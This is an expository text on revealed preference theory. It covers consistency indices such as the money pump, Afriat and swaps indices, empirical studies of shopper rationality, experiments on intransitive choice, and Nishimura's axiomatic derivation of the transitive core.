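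The money pump index is the share of a consumer's spending that a dealer could take from her. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, imagine a dealer who buys each bundle in the month when it costs less and sells it to her in the month when it costs more. He buys (4, 2) for $8 at March prices and sells it to her for $10 at April prices. He buys (3, 3.5) for $9.50 at April prices and sells it to her for $10 at March prices. He makes $2.50 on her $20, so the index is 0.125. The index doesn't depend on whether anyone could actually trade this way.

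If she had bought (5, 0) in April instead of (4, 2), she would still have spent $10, but the bundle would have cost only $5 at March prices. Her Afriat index would still be 0.95, her refined Varian indices would still be 1 and 0.95, and the largest consistent set would still contain one purchase. Only the money pump index would change, from 0.125 to 0.275. The efficiency indices depend only on the weakest link in a cycle, so they don't reflect how much money was at stake in the other links.

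In one version of an extreme example from Echenique and colleagues, a consumer makes a cycle of three purchases, spending 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. On the first two occasions she spent exactly what the next bundle in the cycle would have cost. On the third she spent $1 when the first bundle would have cost one cent. Shrinking the budgets even slightly breaks the cycle, so her Afriat index is a perfect 1. But the dealer could take 99 cents of her $1.20, which gives a money pump index of 0.825.

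The money pump index is calculated for each cycle, so an economist who wants one figure per person must combine the indices, usually by taking their mean or median. Taking the mean can make a consumer look more consistent as her violations increase. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three purchases. The first two form a cycle with an index of 0.25. The third creates two more cycles, with indices of 0.125 and 0.2, so the mean falls to about 0.19 even though the consumer now has three violations instead of one.

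### Computing the indices

Afriat's index is easy to compute, because an economist can narrow down the limit by running the ordinary GARP test at different values of e. The money pump index is much harder to compute. With 26 purchases there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, far too many to list. In a comment on the original paper, *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013) proved that no efficient method is likely to exist for computing the exact mean or median over these cycles.

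Every cycle in a record can be built from a much smaller set of basic cycles, and there are many such sets. Kader samples these sets at random, weights each cycle to correct for how often it appears, and averages. On the supermarket data that Echenique and colleagues used, this takes seconds and gives results close to theirs, which they obtained using only cycles of up to four purchases.

The largest consistent set is also hard to find, because removing one purchase can break several cycles at once. Existing programs solve several classic datasets within a second, but the number of variables they need grows with the square of the number of purchases. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, December 2026) reduces this growth, so that the number of variables rises only in proportion to the number of purchases.

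Their main step is to simplify the Afriat inequalities. They prove that consistency depends only on whether each alternative was cheaper, more expensive or the same price, not on the size of the difference. The inequalities therefore don't need the multipliers λ and use only one number for each purchase. If there are n purchases and one is strictly revealed preferred to another, its number must be higher by at least 1/(n + 1). The failing shopper made two purchases, so her March and April numbers would each have to exceed the other by at least a third, which is impossible.

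### The nearest ranking

Houtman and Maks's measure also works for menus that aren't budgets, where it amounts to finding the ranking that explains the most choices. Apesteguia and Ballester proposed an alternative called the swaps index, which also considers how far a ranking is from explaining each remaining choice. For each choice, they count the options on the menu that the ranking places above the one the person took, then add up the counts. The ranking with the lowest total is the closest to the person's choices, and that total is the index.

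In the four-choice example, the person took x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z} and x from all three. The six possible rankings, best option first, do as follows:

| Ranking | Choices to discard | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1 | 1 |
| x, z, y | 2 | 2 |
| z, x, y | 2 | 2 |
| y, z, x | 2 | 3 |
| y, x, z | 3 | 3 |
| z, y, x | 3 | 4 |

Both measures select x over y over z, at a cost of one. The only choice that doesn't fit is z from {x, z}.

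The two measures can disagree when menus are longer. Suppose someone chooses w over x, x over y and y over z, but takes z from a menu of all four. Discarding either the choice of y over z or the choice from the full menu makes the rest consistent, so Houtman and Maks's measure ties the ranking w, x, y, z with the ranking z, w, x, y. The swaps index counts the better options she passed up, which are three under the first ranking, when she took z from the full menu, and one under the second, when she took y over z. It therefore selects the second ranking, with z at the top.

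There is a reasonable case for treating the ranking nearest to a person's choices as a measure of her welfare if mistakes are rare and independent, and if people seldom overlook several better options at once. Then a ranking that requires one small mistake is more likely to be the true one than a ranking that requires three. Another advantage of Apesteguia and Ballester's method is that it always gives the economist a ranking, however inconsistent the choices are.

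But people also make other kinds of mistakes. Long menus confuse them, so the choice of z from all four options may be the unreliable one. A habit or a default can push many choices the same way, and then the nearest ranking fits the habit and the few good choices are counted as errors. The hotel traveller's nearest ranking is x, y, z even if she likes z best and her star-and-price rule misleads her.

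The result can also depend on a single choice. Without the choice from the full menu, three rankings tie at a cost of one swap: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. That choice alone therefore determines what the economist would call her welfare. The result can also change with how often the economist sees her choose from each menu. If she meets {x, z} twice more and takes z both times, the cost of x, y, z rises to three swaps while that of z, x, y stays at two. The swaps index now ranks z first, although she has only repeated a choice she had already made.

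The nearest ranking is therefore a good summary of what a person tends to choose. To treat it as a summary of what is good for her, an economist must also know that her mistakes are not systematic, and her choices alone don't show this.

### How consistent shoppers are

Varian applied his indices to data from one of the first experiments of this kind. Raymond Battalio and colleagues had studied 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital in New York, who worked for tokens and spent them on things such as cigarettes, candy, clothes and admission to dances. Over seven weeks, the experimenters halved or doubled the prices of groups of goods, so that relative prices varied by a factor of four.

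Nine of the 38 patients violated GARP, and Varian found 14 inefficient choices with his method. Eight of these were 97 to 99 per cent efficient, four were 93 to 96 per cent, one was 91 per cent and one 81 per cent. Varian gives the total number of choices as 256, although 38 patients over seven weeks would make 266. With either total, about 98 per cent of the choices were at least 95 per cent efficient, a threshold he says he chose "perhaps for sentimental reasons".

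These scores are high partly because the indices were refined, which means making only the smallest cuts that break the cycles. Before refinement, one patient's indices were 0.64, 0.59, 0.94 and 0.61 in four of the seven weeks. After refinement, two weeks scored 0.81 and 0.99 and the rest scored 1. Still, many of the violations were tiny in practical terms. Battalio and colleagues reported that for at least five patients, an error of one token could have produced the violation.

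Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) studied a larger and more typical group in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person decided 25 times how to divide points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances for each. The computer drew a new budget line each time, changing how many points in one account a person had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, it picked one decision and paid 25 euro cents for each point in the winning account.

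Afriat's index varied widely across people. Those with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were younger people. Among those mainly responsible for their household's finances, an index one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after the researchers accounted for income, education, occupation and family structure. The link barely changed when they added measures related to people's preferences, beliefs and constraints.

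Choi and colleagues conclude that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions. The correlation with wealth supports this, since people build wealth through many decisions outside the experiment. But the experiment doesn't show that the rankings behind the consistent choices were good. The researchers note that a person may be consistent because he follows a simple rule to cope with a complex problem, in which case the ranking he reveals may not be his true one. Someone who always splits his points equally will never violate GARP, whatever he thinks about risk.

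Echenique and colleagues studied the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. The data covered fourteen categories, such as bacon, cereal and coffee, and they grouped each household's purchases into 26 periods. They found that 396 households violated GARP at least once. The money pump index was typically about 6 per cent of food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213. Poorer, older and less educated households had more severe violations, as in the Dutch experiment, and so did smaller households.

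They then asked whether errors in the recorded prices could explain these violations, because a store's shelf price isn't always what the customer pays. They could not reject this explanation. The test assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period, and its design makes it reject too seldom. So the result shows only that errors in the data might explain the violations.

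A more recent study, Crawford and Pless's *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), found much more inconsistency. It used a year of barcode records from 1,664 Danish households and found that they appear to waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets. Earlier researchers had combined products into categories and days into months, mainly because nobody records a price for a product that nobody bought. Crawford and Pless argue that doing so adds assumptions, and that people actually choose individual items on individual days.

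Daily data have a different problem because people's wants change from day to day. A household that bought milk yesterday may not want milk today at any price, and revealed preference tests that assume fixed preferences count this as inconsistency. Crawford and Pless reply that if the waste were just a product of using daily data, it would not vary systematically with people's states of mind. But people who reported stress or worry about money chose more efficiently than others in similar circumstances. This is good evidence that the measure picks up something real about how people shop, though weaker evidence that the true waste is anywhere near half.

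### Whether random choices would pass

A high consistency score means little if almost anybody would get one. The failing shopper had $10 to spend each month, with rice at $1 and beans at $2 a kilo in March, and the prices swapped in April. She violates GARP only if she buys more than 3⅓ kilos of beans in March and more than 3⅓ kilos of rice in April. Each condition covers a third of that month's budget line, so a shopper who picked at random along each line would meet both only one time in nine. She would pass the other eight times despite having no preferences.

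In 1987 Stephen Bronars turned this idea into a standard benchmark. He took imaginary consumers who choose at random from the same budgets as the real ones, and defined the power of the test as the share of them who violate GARP. That share was about 67 per cent in his calculation, so about a third of the random consumers passed by luck.

Random choices are less likely to pass a consistency test by luck when the test includes more budgets. Choi, Fisman and colleagues, in *Revealing Preferences Graphically* (2007), simulated 25,000 random consumers facing 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 budgets. Random behaviour was very likely to pass with as few decisions as experiments had usually collected. With 50 budgets, the random consumers' efficiency scores fell well below 1. The Dutch experiment therefore used the graphical method, which lets people make many decisions quickly.

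Adding goods, by contrast, makes GARP harder to violate, even though choosing among hundreds of products might seem likely to produce more violations. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behaviour that violates GARP falls exponentially towards zero as the number of goods grows. In their simplest example, with two budgets, about 82 per cent of possible behaviour satisfies GARP with two goods and 95 per cent with three.

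The failing shopper shows why. Rice cost half as much in March as in April, and beans cost twice as much, so the average of the two price ratios, ½ and 2, is 1.25. If she had divided her April spending equally between the goods, her April bundle would have cost 25 per cent more at March prices. But she spent $8 of her $10 on rice, so it would have cost 20 per cent less. Crawford and Tian show that around any cycle at least one average ratio must be above 1, as long as relative prices differ. A violation therefore requires at least one bundle with spending concentrated on goods that are cheaper at the prices used for comparison.

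With two goods, a random division of the budget often leans that far. With a hundred, it nearly always spreads the money widely, for the same reason that a hundred coin tosses nearly always give about half heads. The cost of the bundle at the other prices then stays close to the average, so the cycle doesn't form. The proof requires that price ratios stay within fixed limits and keep differing across goods as the number of goods grows.

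The effect is large at realistic numbers of goods and purchases. Crawford and Tian simulated purchases using price variation from the grocery shopping of 2,100 households in Denver. With ten purchases, more than 90 per cent of random behaviour passes the test once there are nine goods. Fifty purchases make the test only a little stricter, and 95 per cent still passes once there are twenty goods. Budgets that cross more often are a stricter test. With twenty goods and 25 purchases, 60 per cent of random behaviour passes when budgets are drawn as in the Dutch experiment, compared with 99 per cent for the grocery prices.

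An economist can regain some of the test's power by assuming that people's preferences divide into separate groups of goods. With 24 goods and ten purchases, nearly all random behaviour passes GARP, but at most 7 per cent passes if the goods are split into six groups of four. The test then also tests the grouping, so a household may fail only because it groups foods differently from the economist.

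The theorem that nearly all behaviour is consistent when there are many goods seems to conflict with the Danish figures, which cover 49,068 products and imply that households waste half their budgets. Part of the explanation may be that real shopping doesn't resemble a random division of the budget. A Danish household bought about eight products on a typical trip and spent nothing on the rest. Violations require this kind of lopsided spending, which random choice almost never produces. Random choice is still useful for checking a test, even though it doesn't realistically describe a careless shopper.

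### Cycles in pairwise choice

Budget experiments rarely show why a person is inconsistent. Psychologists have looked for cycles more directly, by offering people pairs of options designed to produce them.

Amos Tversky reported the best-known experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. At each step the chance rose by 1 in 24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to ignore these small differences and choose the larger prize. He also expected them to complete a cycle by choosing the last gamble over the first, because the difference in chances between those two was obvious.

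Most of the eight participants showed this pattern across 20 presentations of each pair. But Tversky had chosen them from a larger group because a first session suggested that they were prone to it. The experiment therefore shows that some people can be led into regular cycles, but not how common such people are.

Delayed rewards can produce cycles in a similar way. In *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (2001), Daniel Read found that people discount a reward more heavily for a delay when they judge the delay in parts than when they judge it as a whole. Suppose someone will wait one year only if the reward grows by more than 20 per cent, but will wait two years if it grows by more than 30 per cent. She takes $100 now over $118 in a year, and $118 in a year over $139 in two years, because each extra year adds only about 18 per cent. But she takes $139 in two years over $100 now.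 Peter Roelofsma and Read had already reported cycles among delayed rewards in *Intransitive Intertemporal Choice* (2000).

These cycles are harder to dismiss than a few odd purchases because the psychologists predicted their direction. Random mistakes would produce cycles in both directions about equally often.

### Are the cycles real?

People often answer the same question differently when asked again, so researchers who study cycles have to look at how often a person chooses each option. Tversky considered a person intransitive if she chose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each more than half the time.

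Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that this criterion is wrong because a person's ranking may change from moment to moment but be transitive at every moment. Suppose she spends a third of the time with the ranking x, y, z, a third with y, z, x, and a third with z, x, y. She then chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x two thirds of the time each. She is intransitive by Tversky's criterion even though each of her rankings is transitive.

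Regenwetter and colleagues proposed a different test. Any single transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. So if a person always chooses by some transitive ranking, even one that changes, the proportions of the time she makes each of the three choices can't add up to more than 2. Regenwetter's group applied conditions of this kind to Tversky's data, to later experiments and to a new one of their own, and found that changing transitive rankings could account for the choices of almost all participants.

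Michael Birnbaum, another psychologist, objected that using only proportions discards evidence of intransitivity. Someone might go around the cycle in one direction on half of the days and in the other direction on the other half. She would choose each option in a pair half the time, so the three proportions would add up to 1.5 and she would pass the test, although her choices are never transitive. He also questioned the statistical test's assumption that a person's answers are independent from one trial to the next.

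Birnbaum instead asked people each question at least twice in a session and looked at whole patterns of answers. A person's stable pattern should recur when the questions are repeated, even if the person sometimes slips, whereas a pattern that arose from slips should not. With this analysis, he and his co-authors found few people whose choices cycled consistently. The two sides disagree sharply about method, but both conclude that lasting cycles are less common than Tversky's experiment suggests.

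How to infer welfare from inconsistent choices depends on which account of the noise is right. If a person has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, it makes sense to look for the ranking nearest to her choices. If her ranking changes, there are several to choose from, and the one she holds most often is not obviously the one that is good for her. People who do cycle reliably have no underlying ranking.

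Noise can also explain too much. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares asking people to choose between a safe option and a risky one with asking them what each option is worth to them. These two ways of measuring preferences often disagree. If people have stable preferences but may differ freely in their tastes and in how noisily they decide, most combinations of results are possible, including apparent contradictions. Testing noise as an explanation therefore requires further assumptions about how it behaves.

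### Incomplete or nontransitive?

A person whose choices fit no ranking may have preferences that are incomplete, nontransitive or both. Experiments can distinguish incompleteness from nontransitivity only if they use at least three goods, because choices can then form longer cycles in which no two purchases contradict each other.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) used this in *Ever since Ellsberg* to reanalyse an experiment in which 154 people each divided money among three assets 50 times. Each asset paid out in one of three possible outcomes. People knew that the second outcome had a probability of one third, but knew only that the probabilities of the other two added up to two thirds.

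Anyone who chooses by a complete preference relation satisfies the weak axiom, even if the relation is nontransitive. Dembo and colleagues therefore treat a contradiction between two purchases as a sign of incompleteness, and a longer cycle without such a pair as a sign of nontransitivity. By this standard, the shopper who bought (3, 3.5) and (4, 2) has incomplete preferences, while the lentil buyer, whose three purchases conflict only when considered together, has nontransitive ones.

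Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP perfectly, although most came close, with a median Afriat index of about 0.96. The other 134 all had at least one contradiction between two purchases, and only 25 of them also had longer cycles that contained no such pair. For all but four people, shrinking the budgets enough to remove the pairwise contradictions also removed the longer cycles. The pattern was much the same in a companion experiment with 168 people who knew all three probabilities, so it didn't depend on uncertainty about the probabilities.

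This suggests that pure nontransitivity, the kind Tversky looked for, plays a small part in budget decisions. The case for incompleteness is less secure, because violations of the weak axiom rule out a complete preference only if people follow that preference without error. Someone who has a complete ranking but misplaces the pointer on the screen, or changes her mind between two decisions, can produce the same pairwise contradictions as someone who can't rank the options.

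If many of these people really can't compare some of the options, better data won't fix the nearest-ranking approach. Its indices search only among complete rankings, so an economist who uses them will report a ranking of every pair, even pairs the person can't compare.

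## The transitive core: definition, axioms and proof

Nishimura's transitive core is a more cautious method than finding the nearest ranking. It keeps a revealed preference only if no third option conflicts with it, and leaves the other pairs unranked. He defends it by proving that it is the only method that satisfies six conditions, so the case for it depends largely on how convincing those conditions are.

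### The setting

In Nishimura's setting, an economist observes a person's choice from every pair of options in a set. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y from the same pair, the economist records a tie. The revealed preference relation is therefore complete, but it may contain cycles.

Nishimura attributes cycles in a person's choices to mistakes, not to gaps in her ranking. So when his method leaves a pair unranked, she may still prefer one of the two, but the economist can't tell which.

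A welfare evaluation rule is a function that turns any complete revealed preference relation into a transitive one, which may be incomplete. The result must be transitive because it is a guess at a transitive relation. It may be incomplete because the choices can conflict too much to support a guess about every pair. Nishimura suggests reading an incomplete result as the set of all candidate complete rankings that agree with it. If a rule puts x above y and leaves z unranked, z could be above both, below both or in between.

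The definition alone allows some bad rules. One leaves every pair of options unranked whatever the person chose, which avoids errors but makes the rule useless. Another treats her as indifferent among all the options, even if her choices fit a strict ranking perfectly. In a 2014 draft of the paper, Nishimura explains that leaving a pair unranked, unlike declaring a tie, lets an economist who knows more about the person decide how the two options compare.

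### The definition

Suppose a commuter chose the train over the bus, the bus over a taxi, and a taxi over the train. The two choices that involve the taxi suggest that the bus is better than the train, which conflicts with her choice of the train over the bus.

In general, a third option z conflicts with x ≽ y if y ≻ z ≽ x or y ≽ z ≻ x. That is, z lies between x and y in the wrong direction, with at least one strict preference. The transitive core keeps x ≽ y if no option conflicts with it. Writing x ≽* y for "the core ranks x at least as high as y", the formal definition is that x ≽* y if and only if, for every option z:

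- z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and
- y ≽ z implies x ≽ z.

The two versions are equivalent because the revealed relation is complete. If z ≽ x holds but z ≽ y does not, then y ≻ z ≽ x. If y ≽ z holds but x ≽ z does not, then y ≽ z ≻ x. The core also contains only comparisons that the choices revealed. Every option is at least as good as itself, so setting z = x in the first condition gives x ≽ y.

The core is always transitive. Suppose x ≽* y and y ≽* w. If z ≽ x, then z ≽ y because x ≽* y, and so z ≽ w because y ≽* w. If w ≽ z, then y ≽ z because y ≽* w, and so x ≽ z because x ≽* y. Both conditions therefore hold for x and w, so x ≽* w. The proof does not require the revealed relation to be transitive.

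Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, derive the same relation differently. They look for comparisons a person is sure of. If she is sure that x is at least as good as y, and her choices reveal y ≽ z, they reason that her choices should also reveal x ≽ z. The same conclusion should follow if her choices reveal x ≽ y and she is sure that y is at least as good as z. They show that the transitive core is the largest relation with this property, and mention that mathematicians who study orders already knew it as the "trace".

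*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) gives a reason to use the core that doesn't depend on a complete true ranking. It describes a person by two relations. One is transitive but possibly incomplete and covers the comparisons she finds easy. The other is complete but possibly nontransitive and records what she picks from pairs. The model therefore allows for people who are truly undecided.

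### Three options

A complete relation on three options can fail to be transitive in only three ways, apart from changes of label.

| Revealed preferences | Transitive core |
|---|---|
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x | ranks nothing |
| x ≻ y, x ∼ z, y ∼ z | x above z above y |
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, x ∼ z | x above z, y unranked |

In the strict cycle, each option conflicts with the choice between the other two, so the core ranks no pair of options. An adviser who has only these three choices therefore can't use the core to recommend one option over another.

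When a person prefers x to y but is indifferent between z and each of them, the core ranks x strictly above z and z strictly above y. She treats z as equal to y but prefers x to y, which suggests that x is better than z. She also treats z as equal to x, which suggests that z, like x, is better than y. No comparison with any option conflicts with either conclusion.

The last case is stranger, because the core drops both strict choices and turns the tie between x and z into a strict ranking of x above z. The choice of x over y conflicts with y ≻ z ∼ x, and the choice of y over z conflicts with z ∼ x ≻ y. Nothing conflicts with x ≽ z, because x ≻ y ≻ z.

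This is easier to understand if we ask how the person's choices could be repaired. Changing any one of the three verdicts can make her choices consistent. If the tie is the mistake, her ranking is x, y, z. If the choice of x over y is the mistake, y is best and the other two tie. If the choice of y over z is the mistake, x and z tie for best and y is worst. In every case x is at least as good as z, and in one case it is strictly better. The three repairs agree on nothing else. The other two rows of the table follow the same pattern. With three options, the core contains exactly the comparisons on which all the single-change repairs agree.

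The four-choice example gives two of these relations. The choices from pairs form the strict cycle, so their core is empty. If the economist also uses the choice of x from the full menu, x and z are tied, which gives the relation in the last row. The core then ranks x above z, so the adviser can rule out z.

### The six axioms

Nishimura's six conditions, or axioms, apply to any welfare evaluation rule:

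1. Prudence: the rule ranks x at least as high as y only if x ≽ y.
2. Principle of revealed preferences: if x ≽ y and this comparison is not part of any cycle, the rule ranks x at least as high as y.
3. Neutrality: relabelling the options relabels the inferred comparisons in the same way and changes nothing else.
4. Inverse: reversing every revealed preference reverses every inferred comparison.
5. Downward consistency: if the rule ranks x at least as high as y in a set of options, it also does so in any smaller set that contains both.
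6. Upward consistency: if the rule ranks x at least as high as y in every set of three options that contains both, it also does so in the full set.

Under prudence, an economist may not attribute to a person a preference that her choices never revealed. The economist may set aside a strict choice but may not reverse it. This seriously restricts a theory of mistakes. If she chose y over x by mistake, then x is at least as good for her, but the economist could not conclude this from any amount of evidence from her other choices.

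Under the principle of revealed preferences, the economist accepts what a person's choices reveal unless her other choices conflict with it. Suppose she chooses x over each of y, z and w, but her choices among those three form a cycle. None of her choices conflicts with x being best, so the economist should accept that it is. The weakness of this axiom is that a mistake need not create a cycle. Together with prudence, it requires the economist to accept any transitive revealed relation unchanged, even if it reflects mistakes.

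Neutrality requires the economist to judge choices by their pattern alone. This prevents the economist from favouring options they approve of, but it also excludes useful knowledge. If a traveller chose a hotel with fewer stars and a higher price than the alternative, the economist can't use the stars and price as a reason to suspect that choice in particular.

The inverse axiom is the hardest to justify as a claim about mistakes. Under it, evidence from options ranked above a pair counts the same as evidence from options ranked below it. But people might choose more carefully among good options than among bad ones, in which case the two kinds of evidence would not be equally reliable.

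The argument for downward consistency is that removing options can remove cycles but can't create them. The evidence against a comparison therefore can't grow, so an economist who accepted the comparison before should still accept it. However, an economist who ranked x above y because many other choices supported that ranking has less reason to keep it when those choices are gone.

Upward consistency allows the economist to ignore cycles of more than three options. Nishimura defends this by pointing out that any cycle in a complete relation includes three options that form a cycle themselves. Suppose a ≻ b ≽ c ≽ d ≽ a. If c ≽ a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If not, then a ≻ c, so a, c and d form one. Longer cycles shorten in the same way. A stricter economist could still object that a comparison may belong to a long cycle but to no short one, and that the long cycle is some evidence against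 the comparison.

Each axiom excludes some rule that the other five allow. For example, the rule that ranks nothing violates only the principle of revealed preferences, and the rule that treats everything as tied violates only prudence.

### Why only one rule satisfies all six

Nishimura's Theorem 1 states that, when there are more than three options in total, a welfare evaluation rule satisfies all six axioms if and only if it is the transitive core.

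The core meets the first two axioms because it never adds a comparison, and because any option that conflicts with a comparison puts that comparison in a cycle. It meets neutrality and the inverse axiom because its definition doesn't depend on labels and treats options above and below a pair alike. Downward consistency holds because a smaller set has fewer options that could conflict with a comparison. Upward consistency holds because each conflict involves only one option outside the pair.

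The harder part is to show that no other rule satisfies the axioms. Take any rule that does. If it ranks x at least as high as y in the full set, then by downward consistency it also does so in every set of three that contains both. Upward consistency gives the converse. The rule's rankings in sets of three therefore determine all its other rankings. It remains to show that the axioms allow only one result for each kind of three-option relation.

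If the relation is transitive, prudence and the principle of revealed preferences leave it unchanged.

Relabelling x as y, y as z and z as x leaves the strict cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x unchanged, so by neutrality the rule must keep all three comparisons or none. It keeps none, because if it kept all three, y above z and z above x would imply y above x, which would violate prudence.

Now suppose x ≻ y and both tie with z. The only cycle goes from x to y to z and back to x. The comparisons x ≽ z and z ≽ y are not part of it, so the rule must keep both, and by transitivity it ranks x at least as high as y. The ties also include z ≽ x and y ≽ z. Reversing every preference and then swapping the labels x and y gives back the original relation, but turns each of these two comparisons into the other. By the inverse axiom and neutrality, the rule therefore keeps both or neither. If it kept both, it would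 have to rank y at least as high as x, which prudence forbids. So it keeps neither, and ranks x above z and z above y.

The last case is x ≻ y ≻ z with x and z tied. The comparison x ≽ z is not part of any cycle, so the rule keeps it. The same reversal argument, swapping x and z, shows that the rule keeps either both x over y and y over z, or neither. If it keeps both, it must drop z ≽ x, because z ≽ x and x ≽ y would put z at least as high as y. Three results are still possible: x above z, with y unranked; x tied with z, with y unranked; and x above y above z. Nishimura excludes two of them by adding a fourth option, w.

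Suppose the rule keeps x and z tied. Let w be worse than x and z but better than y, so that x ≻ w, z ≻ w and w ≻ y.

- In {x, z, w} the revealed preferences are transitive, so the rule keeps z tied with x. It also does so in {x, y, z}, by assumption. By upward consistency, it ranks z at least as high as x among all four options.
- The preferences in {x, y, w} are transitive too, so the rule ranks x at least as high as w in both of the three-option sets that contain them, and therefore among all four.
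- By transitivity, it ranks z at least as high as w, and by downward consistency it does so in {y, z, w}. But there the choices form the strict cycle z ≻ w ≻ y ≻ z, in which the rule can't rank anything.

Suppose instead that the rule ranks x above y above z. This time let w lose to z but beat x and y.

- The preferences in {x, z, w} are z ≻ w ≻ x with x and z tied, which is the original pattern with new labels. By neutrality, the rule ranks w above x there. It does the same in {x, y, w}, where the preferences are transitive, so it ranks w at least as high as x among all four.
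- It ranks x above y in {x, y, z} by assumption and in {x, y, w} because the preferences are transitive, so it also ranks x at least as high as y among all four.
- By transitivity and downward consistency, it ranks w at least as high as y in {y, z, w}. But w ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w is again a strict cycle.

The only remaining possibility is that x ranks above z and y is unranked, which is the ranking the core gives. If there were only three options in total, this argument would not work and the theorem would be false, because a rule that ranked x above y above z in this case would satisfy all six axioms.

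Other reasonable axioms lead to other methods. In *Welfare criteria from choice*, Horan and Sprumont (2016) also require neutrality, and that the method accept the choices of a fully consistent person. But they look for methods that always return a strict ranking of every option. This would be impossible from pairwise choices alone, since neutrality allows no such ranking of a strict cycle. They therefore also use choices from larger menus, because a choice from {x, y, z} can break the symmetry.

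### One odd choice among five options

Suppose a person chooses from every pair of options numbered 1 to 5. She takes the higher number in nine of the ten pairs, but she takes 1 over 5, which looks out of place.

All ten comparisons are part of some cycle. Her choice of 3 over 2, for example, belongs to the cycle 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 5 ≻ 3. A rule that kept only the comparisons outside cycles would therefore infer nothing. The transitive core ranks 4 above 3 above 2, because no single option conflicts with any of these comparisons. It leaves 1 and 5 unranked, because she chose 1 over 5, 5 over each of 2, 3 and 4, and each of those three over 1. Every comparison involving 1 or 5 is therefore part of a three-option cycle, such as 4 ≻ 1 ≻ 5 ≻ 4, in which the third option conflicts with the choice between the other two.

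Nishimura describes the core as dropping only the most conflicting preferences. With five options, it drops seven of the ten comparisons. With 100 options and the same single exception, it drops a much smaller share, keeping 4,753 of the 4,950 comparisons, and still leaves only two options unranked.

The nearest ranking is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, which contradicts only her choice of 1 over 5. Any ranking with 1 above 5 would contradict at least three choices, because for each of options 2, 3 and 4 it would contradict either her choice of that option over 1 or her choice of 5 over that option. If each choice independently had a one-in-ten chance of being a mistake, her choices would be at least 81 times as likely under the nearest ranking as under any ranking with 1 above 5.

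If mistakes are independent and rare, the core discards good evidence because its definition takes third options one at a time. The sets {1, 2, 5}, {1, 3, 5} and {1, 4, 5} each contain a strict cycle, and no single cycle shows which choice is wrong. The economist has to consider the cycles together to see that they share the choice of 1 over 5, which is therefore the likely mistake.

The nearest ranking also violates two of the axioms. It puts 5 above 1, which violates prudence because she chose 1 over 5. It also violates downward consistency, because it puts 5 above 4 when all five options are present, but if the economist saw only her choices among 1, 4 and 5, three rankings would be equally near and 5 would no longer rank above 4. Someone who finds the nearest ranking obviously right in this example therefore has a reason to doubt those axioms.

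The core's caution helps when one cause produces several mistakes. Suppose 5 is the worst option for her, but a salesman talked her into taking it over 2, 3 and 4. He was away when she compared it with 1. The nearest ranking then puts her worst option first, while the core ranks 4, 3 and 2 correctly and leaves 5 unranked. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bouacida and Martin, 2020) similarly describes the nearest ranking as less conservative, because it uses how often a person faces each menu to settle cases that the core leaves open.

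Caution is a drawback for an adviser who has to recommend something. The core ranks no option above 1, 4 or 5, so it rules out only 2 and 3. Option 1 remains a candidate, although it lost to three of the other four.

Another method is to count wins, which Ariel Rubinstein studied as a way to rank players in a tournament. Options 5 and 4 win three times each, 3 wins twice, and 2 and 1 win once each. This method agrees with the core on the ranking of 4, 3 and 2, but ties 5 with 4 and 2 with 1. In his 2014 draft, Nishimura suggests that the method may be too bold, since these ties conflict with the natural ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The core is compatible with both the win count and the natural ranking.

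### The covering relation

The transitive core closely resembles the covering relation in voting theory. Majority preferences can form cycles, as one person's choices can, and in the late 1970s political scientists looked for a transitive part of the majority relation that could still guide a decision. Peter Fishburn defined x as covering y if everything that beats x also beats y, while Nicholas Miller required that x beat everything that y beats.

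Duggan (2011) notes in *Uncovered Sets* that when there are no ties, all the usual versions of covering coincide and also match the core. When there are ties, they can differ. Miller (2006) lists ten versions in *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*. One combines Fishburn's condition with Miller's, and the political scientist Richard McKelvey called it weak dominance. For a complete relation, this is exactly the transitive core. Fishburn's condition, "if z beats x, then z beats y", is equivalent to saying that y ≽ z implies x ≽ z, and Miller's condition corresponds to the other half of the definition in the same way.

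Suppose again that x ≻ y and both tie with z. Only y loses to anything, so Fishburn's condition ranks x and z equally, above y. Only x beats anything, so Miller's condition ranks x above y and z, which tie. Requiring both conditions ranks x first, z second and y third.

Each one-sided condition violates the inverse axiom. If every preference is reversed, so that y ≻ x, Fishburn's condition ties y and z above x. The inverse axiom requires y to be above x and z, which are tied. Nishimura notes that the covering relation, which he defines by Fishburn's condition, satisfies the other five axioms. The choice between covering and the core therefore depends on the inverse axiom, which has the weakest justification of the six. Nishimura also shows that the core recovers sensible preferences in several models of choice where covering does not.

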